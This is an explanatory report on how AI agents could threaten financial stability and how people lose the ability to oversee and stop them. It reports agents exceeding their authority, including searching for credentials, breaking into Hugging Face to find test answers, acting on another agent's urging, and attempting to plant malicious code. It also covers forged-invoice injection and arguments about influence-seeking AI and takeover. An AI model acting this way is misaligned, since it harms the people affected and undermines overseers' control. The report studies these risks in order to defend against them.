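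*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, December 2025), a broader report from the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, ranks the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk by importance. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by dependence on a few providers, the use of similar models, excessive trust in AI and, in fifth place, speed. This order is an expert judgement based largely on existing research, and the report says the implications for systemic risk "remain poorly understood". The ranking gives some support to the view that agents' speed is less worrying than the difficulty of monitoring them.

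In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). The study found that firms using AI for quite different tasks can still share a risk because they depend on the same providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Its evidence came from surveys, banks and investment funds. For instance, about 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up by about 6.5 percentage points in a year. Such figures show growing dependence on AI, but not how agents would trade in a crisis. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also stresses reliance on a small group of suppliers, along with cyber threats.

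Officials in the United States and Europe take seriously the danger that trading agents will react alike. In his November speech, Barr also mentioned traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data, EconoTimes reports. But the Bank of England's committee concluded that month that agents play a limited part in the functions on which the financial system depends. Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, said in the autumn that most uses of AI in finance involve limited autonomy, although agents are starting to get more discretion over trading strategies, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

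Traders don't expect agents to replace them soon, partly because an agent could go rogue and partly because they value human relationships, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). But they have an interest in believing this, because their jobs are at stake. The Bank of England expects that firms may hand over more decisions to AI if it begins to beat their older models in tests, and a firm would find it hard to wait once its competitors had done so.

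## How people lose the ability to notice and stop agents

An automatic halt to trading works because a program watches prices and has the power to stop the market. For most agents that edit files or pay bills, this job falls to a person. *Human oversight* is people's ability to see what agents are doing, judge it, and stop or reverse it in time. They can lose it in four ways, which discussions of "losing control" often run together:

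- They can't keep up, because agents act faster than anyone can read.
- They can't see what an agent did, because the information they get leaves out what matters.
- They have no means to stop it, because somebody else has the off switch or nobody does.
- They can no longer afford to stop it, because too much work depends on it.

Any of these can happen without the others. Summer Yue knew her agent was deleting her email but couldn't stop it from her phone. A hospital could have complete records of its agents' actions and a working off switch, and still not dare to use it.

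### More actions than anyone can read

Suppose an office manager supervises 20 agents, each taking 30 actions an hour. If she needs 20 seconds to read and judge each action, she needs 200 minutes to review the 600 actions they take in an hour.

If one person supervises 20 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, and she needs 20 seconds to review an action, she can keep up with only six of the agents, even without a break. To keep up with all 20, she would have to judge each action in six seconds. If the agents have to wait for her approval, they get only 30% of their work done. If they carry on and she reviews their actions afterwards, her backlog grows by 140 minutes of reviewing every hour and reaches almost 19 hours by the end of an eight-hour day. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the agents take about five harmful actions that day, and she will probably have reviewed only one or two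 of them by the evening.

Most people don't run 20 agents, and reviewing one agent at this pace would take only ten minutes an hour. Many actions, such as opening a file, hardly need review. If only 5% of the 600 actions could do any harm, the manager could check those 30 in ten minutes. But a person or a program would have to pick them out, and she would never see a harmful action that they missed.

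*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's plan, tools and results. Reid and colleagues warn that people can be overloaded in this way long before they miss a serious failure. A firm may therefore believe that people are reviewing its agents when they are only clicking "approve".

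### How often people approve without reading

The best data come from Anthropic's reports on its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of its permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped checking, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a careful reader will approve about as many. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, so they do object to some of what the agent proposes.

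Many users have stopped the agent from asking for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking.

Anthropic also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so human review after the checker would have made little difference.

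The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real owners. Anthropic published the result when it was making the automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly. But even if real owners caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss almost half.

People seem to approve more of an agent's actions as they gain experience with it. New users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which draws on an Anthropic study. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that habit, fatigue and pressure to finish may also explain repeated approvals.

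However, experienced users also interrupt their agents more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing. This is a fair objection to the most pessimistic reading of the approval figures. Someone who steps in when the work looks wrong may be a better overseer than someone who approves every step, but only if they are watching the agent, and people often use agents to avoid having to watch the work.

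*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a mostly reliable automated aid missed events that the aid failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than people without one. Some also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. People might therefore check a more reliable agent less closely, making its rare errors harder to catch.

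### What an approval request leaves out

Reading an agent's request for approval carefully helps only if the request contains the right information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31 cases, a few of which were also among the 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script may contain any instructions. The analysis covers only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often review prevents damage.

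Agents can cause harm through a series of actions that each look reasonable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Suppose an agent saves a list of salaries in a folder that only the accountant can open. An hour later, it gives a builder access to the folder because he needs a floor plan stored there. The builder can now see the salaries. If the office manager's 20 agents are all working, they take about 600 other actions between the two steps.

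The paper also cites Wang, who shows that a computer can carry out a different action from the one the user approved, and Li and others, who find that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. An agent's account may be wrong even without an attacker. Replit's agent, for example, said a database was lost when it could be recovered. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers still treat an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do.

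### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also do harm by trying too hard to complete its task. Anthropic calls such agents "overeager". Security expert Bruce Schneier calls unsanctioned actions of this kind "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job whose name looked most similar, which could have been a colleague's. Another agent couldn't log in to a service and began searching the computer for other credentials.

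Permission settings often fail to stop agents from doing more than their owners wanted, because they define where an agent may act but not how much it should do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several practitioners described agents that did more than expected without leaving their assigned workspace. In an early test, Anthropic's automatic checker missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of those cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

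Two test incidents in July 2026 were much more serious. In one, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to look for a test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. One agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent told it to. Other agents refused to take part.

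Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

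In both incidents, people took much longer to notice the problem than to stop it. AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. An OpenAI team saw early signs in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand their importance. An alert exposed the activity on July 19, about a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on those tests. Specialists took days to notice, so an ordinary owner could well take longer.

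Experts disagree about whether to call such agents "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward rejects the word because the agent did what it was asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research accepts it because the agent went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Neither thinks the agent had malicious goals of its own, so the case shows that an agent can do harm without them.

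The two incidents are weak evidence about consumer products. The testers had switched off safety filters and set tasks that required hacking, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. The result of ten runs in 122 therefore doesn't mean that 8% of people's agents will attack strangers. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. An agent paying an electrician can also finish its task easily, and can ask its owner if it gets stuck.

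The tests show that these models can carry out such attacks and that their training doesn't always prevent them. The hundredfold reduction may not apply to home agents that use the same model, and a downloaded model runs without the filters that a provider runs on its servers.

### Who can switch off an agent

| Where the agent and its model run | Who can stop the agent | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
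| The provider hosts both | The owner can cancel her task, and the provider can stop all its agents | Payments already on their way |
| The agent runs at home and uses a provider's model | The owner can shut down the program, and the provider can refuse its requests | Ordinary programs that the agent has already started |
| The agent and a downloaded model both run at home | Whoever controls the computer | Everything, until that person acts |

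A model provider that cuts off a home agent stops it from choosing further actions, but the owner can often connect it to another company's model within minutes. The provider may also be unable to tell a dangerous agent from other software that sends similar requests, and if it withdraws the model from everyone, it also stops agents that are working properly. The developer of a downloadable model can stop offering it but can't delete the copies people already have. Banks and mail services can still block the accounts an agent uses if they recognise the problem.

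In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to restrict or shut down their most powerful models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident, such as unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A shared payment fault that cost a million owners $500 each would cause $500 million in damage, five times the second threshold.

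The bill covers companies that offer models through a hosted service or an interface and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A shutdown order would not reach copies that people had already downloaded. Before giving an order, officials would have to establish that an incident had occurred outside structured testing and consult two other departments, by which time a fast failure might be over. The US government has already used export controls to block access to hosted models, temporarily cutting off new Anthropic models in June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

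### When stopping costs too much

Suppose a wholesaler suspects a fault in the agents that process its orders. Stopping them for a day to investigate would cost $20,000, while a fault would do $200,000 of damage if the agents kept running. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, which is the cost of stopping divided by the damage it would prevent.

A few years later, the staff who could process orders by hand have left, and a day without agents costs the wholesaler $100,000. It should now stop the agents only if the chance of a fault exceeds 50%. Early warnings are rarely that clear, so a manager who acts sensibly will let more real faults continue, even though her off switch still works as well as before.

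A government faces the same problem on a larger scale. In an article about his bill, Lieu wrote that there was currently no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". The bill therefore tells officials to consider smaller steps, such as slowing a model down or moving essential work to a backup, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

It is hard to measure how dependent people already are on agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They may still be able to work without it, so a better measure would be how much of their work they could still do after a month without any agent.

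People's ability to notice and stop agents depends partly on their skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that automating most of a job leaves people with the parts that are too hard to automate, while taking away the practice they need to do them well. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to agents. An accountant who spends five years approving an agent's entries may become worse at both keeping the books and noticing a false entry. Beginners may never learn to do either. People can avoid this loss by practising without automation, but a firm has to pay for that practice when nothing seems to be wrong.

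### The long-run argument about dependence

Some AI safety researchers think that dependence could eventually make a failure permanent. In *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano describes a "correlated automation failure" from which society couldn't recover. His argument has four main premises:

1. People give AI systems more and more of society's work because the systems do well on the measures people use.
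2. Some systems seek influence and behave well only while that helps them get it. Tests can't reliably identify them, since appearing trustworthy is also a way to gain influence.
3. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts some systems, and their failures push others into conditions for which nobody trained them.
4. By then, people can't run society without these systems or remove them.

The first premise is already partly true in programming, though much less so in most other work. The second is the most speculative. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often influence-seeking systems would arise, and Anthropic says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. The July incidents support only the weaker claim that agents may break rules to reach a goal someone has given them.

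Without the second premise, many systems could still fail together because they share a fault, and the disaster could be very large, but people would have a much better chance of repairing them. Christiano thinks the main difference from an ordinary accident is that powerful systems would remain afterwards and keep seeking influence. He also warns that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that convinces them to prepare. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that delegation to AI would eventually become impossible to reverse, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI system that didn't want to reverse it.

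Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems secretly seek power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need their work.
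3. If AI replaces that work, people lose influence in both ways.
4. Where a system already rewards harming people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when rich companies influence laws.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and might even be unable to secure what they need to survive.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for its police and army would need its citizens even less.

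In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson disputes the third claim. Even if nobody earned wages, he argues, people would still own companies and other capital, and governments could tax AI's earnings. He expects this to concentrate power among a few owners and officials instead of taking it from everyone. His rough guess is that all people losing power even though AI works as intended is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. But people who own nothing could still lose power, and ownership protects the others only while a state enforces it.

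Davidson also thinks that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged, and that giving decisions to trustworthy AI might be good for them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people might keep control of what they care about without controlling AI systems directly. An owner whose bank enforces a spending limit has some of this control, because she can limit her losses without checking everything her agent does.

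Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the resistance that could reduce it. The decision by several US banks to block customers' agents is a small example. Jedlička still thinks that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper, answers the objection that institutions will protect people. It concludes that institutions are enough to protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them only while what the AI would lose without their help, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 25% of all resources, and the AI would lose 20% without their help and another 10% in a conflict. The AI then has reason to leave people their share,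 because taking it would mean losing 30%. If the AI comes to need people less and the 20% falls to 5%, it would lose only 15% and no longer has that reason. The paper accepts that laws would still protect people if those laws remained binding after people had lost their leverage. Its conclusion also doesn't apply to an AI that cares about people.

All of this assumes far more capable and widespread AI than today's personal agents. But one part of the argument can already be tested. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that oversee AI strictly to lose out to firms that don't. The office manager who approves every action gets 180 actions an hour from her agents, while a competitor who approves none gets 600. So far, British financial firms have mostly kept agents away from trades and payments despite such pressure. If they start removing human approval from those tasks because their competitors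 have, rather than because the agents have become safer, that would be evidence for this view.

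## Limits that contain the damage

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions protects her very little once she stops reading the requests. Other limits work without her attention. A bank can refuse to send more than $200 a day however convincing a forged invoice is, and a backup that the agent can't reach survives anything the agent deletes. The main limits differ in what they change:

| What the limit changes | Main measures | What can still go wrong |
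|---|---|---|
| How often agents fail | Keeping strangers' text away from powerful tools; checks on add-ons | A rare failure can be as large as before |
| How many fail together | A mix of models; staged updates | Different models share some errors |
| How far a failure spreads | Narrow permissions; spending caps; approved payees; cancelling keys; identity for agents | The agent can misuse the access it still has |
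| How fast it moves | Delays; automatic halts | Somebody has to use the time gained |
| How much people can undo | Backups; reversible payments; confirmation of irreversible steps | Leaked secrets stay leaked |

Halving an agent's error rate halves the average loss but leaves the largest possible loss unchanged. A spending cap makes that largest loss much smaller, even though errors remain just as frequent, so it is usually more useful for preventing a catastrophe.

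### Permissions no wider than the task

Security engineers have long followed the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, applied the principle to banks' agents in its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. An agent that handles a shop's invoices might be allowed to read one mail folder and prepare payments, but not to delete files or change the bank account's settings. These limits would not make the agent harder to fool, but a thief who fooled it would gain less.

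Permissions also have to be current when the agent uses them. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, somebody notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this.

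A stronger measure is to separate the agent that reads strangers' text from the agent that acts. An invoice could pass between them as follows:

1. A reading agent opens the email. It has no tools for paying, sending or deleting anything.
2. It fills in a form with fixed fields for the supplier, the sum, the account number and the due date.
3. An ordinary program checks the form, for example that the supplier's name is one the shop knows and that the sum is a number.
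4. A paying agent receives the form but never sees the email.

No field could hold a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox. But if the invoice is forged, the false account number passes all four steps, because they check the format of the information and not whether it is true.

Separation can also protect secrets. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work with placeholders instead of a customer's name and date of birth. The agents can't leak these details because they never have them. A separate program inserts the real details only for recipients allowed to have them.

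The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer, where people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. These tests give good reason to limit agents firmly, but they don't show how well the limits work. Reid and colleagues present their controls as options that could help in principle, and nobody seems to have measured how much harm the controls prevent in everyday use.

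### A forged invoice, with and without limits

Suppose the shop owner has $18,000 in her current account, $30,000 in linked savings and a $5,000 overdraft. A thief copies the electrician's invoice for $4,800, replaces the account number with his own and emails it to her. Her agent pays it. If the thief stops there, she loses $4,800. But he now knows that the agent acts on his emails, so he can send more, and she could lose up to $53,000, which is all the money the agent can reach.

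The table shows the most the thief can get in a week if the bank enforces the limits and the agent can't change them.

| Limit on the agent | Largest possible loss in a week | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | $53,000 | Nothing |
| $200 a day | $1,400 | The agent can't pay larger bills on time |
| Approved payees only | Nothing, or $53,000 if the thief's account gets onto the list | She has to approve each new supplier |
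| 24-hour delay | Nothing if she checks every day, or $53,000 if she doesn't | The agent can't make urgent payments |
| All three | Nothing, or $1,200 if the thief's account is on the list and she checks only at the end of the week | All of these |

With all three limits, the worst case is $1,200 rather than $1,400, because the last day's payment is still pending when she checks and she can cancel it.

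Each limit has a gap that another one covers. With only the daily cap, the agent could still pay the forged $4,800 invoice in 24 instalments. The list of payees stops that, but the thief might pose as the electrician, say he has changed banks, and persuade the owner to approve the new account. She can prevent this by calling the number on an old invoice before approving the account. The three limits are a minor inconvenience for a shop that mostly pays small, regular bills, but a much bigger one for a builder who has to pay for materials the same morning.

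A spending limit's effectiveness depends on who enforces it. If the owner only tells the agent to spend no more than $200, she is relying on the program that the thief has misled. Even a limit in the payment software fails if the agent can change it, as most of the AI models tested on cryptocurrency wallets could.

The same limits have a larger effect when many agents fail together. If one attack misled a million agents that could each reach $10,000, the thieves could take up to $10 billion. A $200 daily cap would reduce that to $200 million on the first day. With a 24-hour delay, people could stop the attack before any money moved. Even if only one owner in a thousand checked her pending payments that day, a thousand people could warn their banks. The banks would then need a way to cancel all the suspicious payments at once.

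Delays of this kind have a precedent in Britain, where banks have been allowed since October 2024 to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they suspect fraud.

### Undoing an action and cancelling a key

While an agent works on a long task, a firm can save copies of its files and databases at regular points and restore the last good copy if the agent makes a mistake. This can't undo effects outside the firm's control, such as an email already sent or goods a supplier has already shipped. For deals between firms, Reid and colleagues therefore suggest a clearance period in which either side can still cancel, and human approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment.

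Such approval probably works best if agents ask for it rarely. Anthropic's paid testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many approval requests. Asking people to confirm only irreversible steps should keep them more alert, although most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

The owner of an agent can cancel a stolen key only once she knows about the theft. Keys that expire automatically limit the damage in the meantime. A thief who copies a key at a random moment can use it for six months on average if it lasts a year, and for 30 minutes if it lasts an hour. Short-lived keys are awkward for agents that run for months, because something has to keep issuing new ones. An attacker who controls the agent itself may receive the new keys too.

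Whole banks may also need better ways to recover. Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022, or whether the most important firms should be able to rebuild their main systems quickly on empty machines. These were questions for regulators, and she did not announce any requirements.

### Checks on add-ons, and a mix of models

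An add-on's publisher can attach a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can verify. An agent can then refuse the add-on if somebody has altered it. However, the signature only identifies the publisher, and criminals can sign their own malware. Marketplaces therefore also have to inspect add-ons and remove bad ones quickly, including from computers that have already installed them.

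Inspection is becoming harder because agents write more of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work by Britain's AI Security Institute on servers that offer such tools. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

A single fault affects fewer agents when they run on a mix of models, although models from different companies still make some of the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues consider using different models especially useful when one model checks another's work.

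### Emergency brakes for whole markets

US stock exchanges already have *circuit breakers* that stop trading for everyone, both people and programs. They halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

Breeden suggested studying whether markets need safeguards for AI trading, such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse. The Bank of England is exploring the idea through its simulations with the BIS and the Bundesbank but has not adopted it. The same work could examine whether trading agents' objectives should include public goals, such as a stable market.

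Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that agents act in milliseconds while existing safeguards take minutes, hours or days, so "the brakes may simply arrive too late". This objection applies more strongly to emergency loans, which people have to arrange, than to circuit breakers, because an exchange's computers can stop trading almost as fast as agents can trade. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause was enough for buyers to start returning.

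Outside the exchanges, often nobody can slow or stop a mass reaction by agents. Reid and colleagues imagine agents that choose insurance or energy suppliers for their owners. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a huge number of agents switch to it. It raises the price to cope with the demand, so they all switch again. A marketplace could require a delay before each switch, or pause switching when too many agents move together. But if the switching spreads across several platforms, no single operator can stop it. No standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt, and it is unclear what would protect an operator from legal claims over the halt.

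Halts can also do harm. China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016, and it closed the market on two of the first four trading days. Many investors seem to have sold early because they feared they would soon be unable to sell, and the regulator suspended the rule within the week. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the exact triggers from agents so that agents can't exploit them. This might also reduce the rush to sell, but it would make planning harder for honest firms.

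Stopping agents does more harm when people depend on the service. Suppose agents order medicines for 10,000 pharmacies and a fault affects 100 of them. Stopping every agent protects those 100 from wrong orders but leaves the other 9,900 without deliveries until people take over. The FSB's draft includes a kill switch that moves work from agents to people in stages. This works only if enough people still know how to do the work.

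### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB published the final version of its 12 practices on October 15, 2026. Four concern the whole firm. Senior managers should oversee the firm's AI strategy, make clear who is responsible for what, include AI in ordinary risk management, and keep all of this up to date. The other eight concern each use of AI. Firms should assess its risks, choose suitable technology, look after the data, understand how the system reaches its results, test its performance, keep effective human oversight, defend it against cyberattacks, and manage their dependence on outside suppliers.

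The June draft is more specific about agents. It suggests that one or two people approve payments above a set value, that agents have no direct access to payment systems, and that firms keep a record of every agent's transactions. It also says firms should investigate when staff approve everything an agent recommends. A harder problem in the draft, highlighted in The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, is that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. Another AI agent may therefore have to help monitor it.

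The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now stresses that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This seems sensible, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to have common sense.

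The practices are not binding, but the law firm Skadden expects them to influence how national supervisors treat banks (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Some banks claim to follow many of them already. JPMorganChase, for example, told the FSB that it uses least privilege, circuit breakers and human overrides for its agents. The FSB's practices cover agents that financial firms use themselves, so they would do little for a shop owner whose own agent accepts a forged invoice.

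### Who an agent is, and who answers for it

A bank can refuse payments from a hijacked agent only if it knows which agent it is dealing with. Some payment companies have begun to provide this information. Mastercard's Agent Pay opened in Australia in January 2026 and, according to Reid and colleagues, lets the shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made a purchase.

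On the open internet, agents can identify themselves by adding a marker to their web requests, for example under a standard called Web Bot Auth, or by presenting a signed digital credential. The technical standards for such credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with the early days of encrypted websites. Encryption became nearly universal after a service called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Agents have no equivalent service yet, and usually nobody can vouch for an OpenClaw agent running on somebody's home computer.

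Verifying who runs each agent would also help expose crowds of fake agents. If every Moltbook account had been tied to a verified person, anyone could have seen how few people were behind them. People would lose some privacy, since they could no longer run such agents anonymously.

Courts have so far been reluctant to let firms blame their software. Better Markets recounts that when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. Better Markets also cites the law professor Deborah DeMott, who says that an AI system can't be an "agent" in the legal sense. The law therefore tends to treat it as a tool of the company that uses it. Better Markets expects courts to move towards strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI agents cause even if it was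 not careless.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The FSB's 12 practices | Voluntary |
| Market-wide kill switches for AI trading | Under study |
| Circuit breakers on US stock exchanges | Binding |
| Identity standards for agents on the open internet | Voluntary |
| California's ban on the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously | Binding since January 2026 |
| EU directive on strict liability for defective products, including software | Binding on EU countries, which must apply it from December 9, 2026 |

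The EU directive covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of personal files, but not money that an agent sends to the wrong account. US banking regulators updated their guidance on the risks of banks' models in April 2026 but left out agents, Better Markets notes. The British government plans to consult on how payment rules should deal with agents, according to Breeden's speech.

Liability gives companies a reason to build limits into their agents, but only up to the amount they can pay. A start-up worth $10 million loses everything whether its agents cause $10 million of damage or $500 million, so the threat of being sued gives it little extra reason to prevent the larger loss.

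### Why limits wear away

The strongest objection to relying on these limits is that people remove the ones that get in their way. Many Claude Code users start sessions with permission checks switched off, and some people whose agents damaged their files had let the agents act without asking. Owners of personal agents don't need a risk department's permission to remove limits. Reid and colleagues add that the big office software companies are building agents into everyday tools, so people with no technical background now get them by default.

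A bank that delays its customers' payments by a day may lose some customers to a competitor that doesn't. Reid and colleagues make a similar argument about shared resources: a firm whose agents hold back from using them up will soon lose out to firms whose agents don't. They cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models shared a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues conclude that limits on shared resources have to come from rules that apply to everyone. A legal minimum delay for all banks would work in the same way.

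Default limits can also help, because many people never change them. Most Claude Code sessions, for example, did not begin with permission checks switched off. But a minority without limits can account for most of the damage. If a quarter of the million owners removed their $200 cap, a successful attack on all million owners could take $2.65 billion in a day instead of $200 million, and 94% of the money would come from the accounts without a cap.

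## How serious the risk is, according to experts, insurers and past disasters

A theft of $2.65 billion in a day would be smaller than the losses from the worst software failures so far, none of which involved AI agents. The evidence on how likely agents are to cause a loss that large or larger comes from expert opinion, those earlier failures, what insurers are willing to cover, and the agents' short record, but none of these gives a reliable probability.

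### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 people from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Of the 272, 163 came from 826 tracked invitations and the rest came through a public form and professional networks. Many worked at universities, and nine at leading AI companies.

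The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 109 of them claimed expertise in "multi-agent risks", a category that covers cascading failures as well as collusion and conflict between agents.

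For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Ten points for the top level meant the expert saw a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. If several kinds of harm were possible, experts had to base their ratings on the most severe, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study.

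Assuming nobody takes new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or designing weapons, a 21.5% chance. Multi-agent risks were not among the five they expected to be most severe or the five they most often chose as a top concern. But even assuming governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance. For multi-agent risks, that means at least 1% a year.

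They rank lower partly because of how the list divides up the dangers. A hijacked agent counts as a security vulnerability, and an agent that misreads an invoice counts as a lack of robustness. Dependence on agents falls largely under overreliance, which came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". On that view, the figures for cyberattacks and other risks already include some of the danger from agents, which can't be separated out using the survey.

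Other experts thought groups of agents were a serious danger in themselves. One feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of agents that nobody could turn them off to find a fault. Another worried less about a single very powerful AI than about many that coordinate faster than people can intervene. A third expected many narrow agents, each slightly misdirected, to do smaller amounts of damage rather than cause a single disaster.

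The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. They typically rated the expected harm "substantial", the middle level, but differed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe. Some of their other disagreements were about values. For example, Saeri and colleagues point out that more data can't settle whether cloud companies should be held responsible for harm done by groups of agents.

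### How far to trust the estimates

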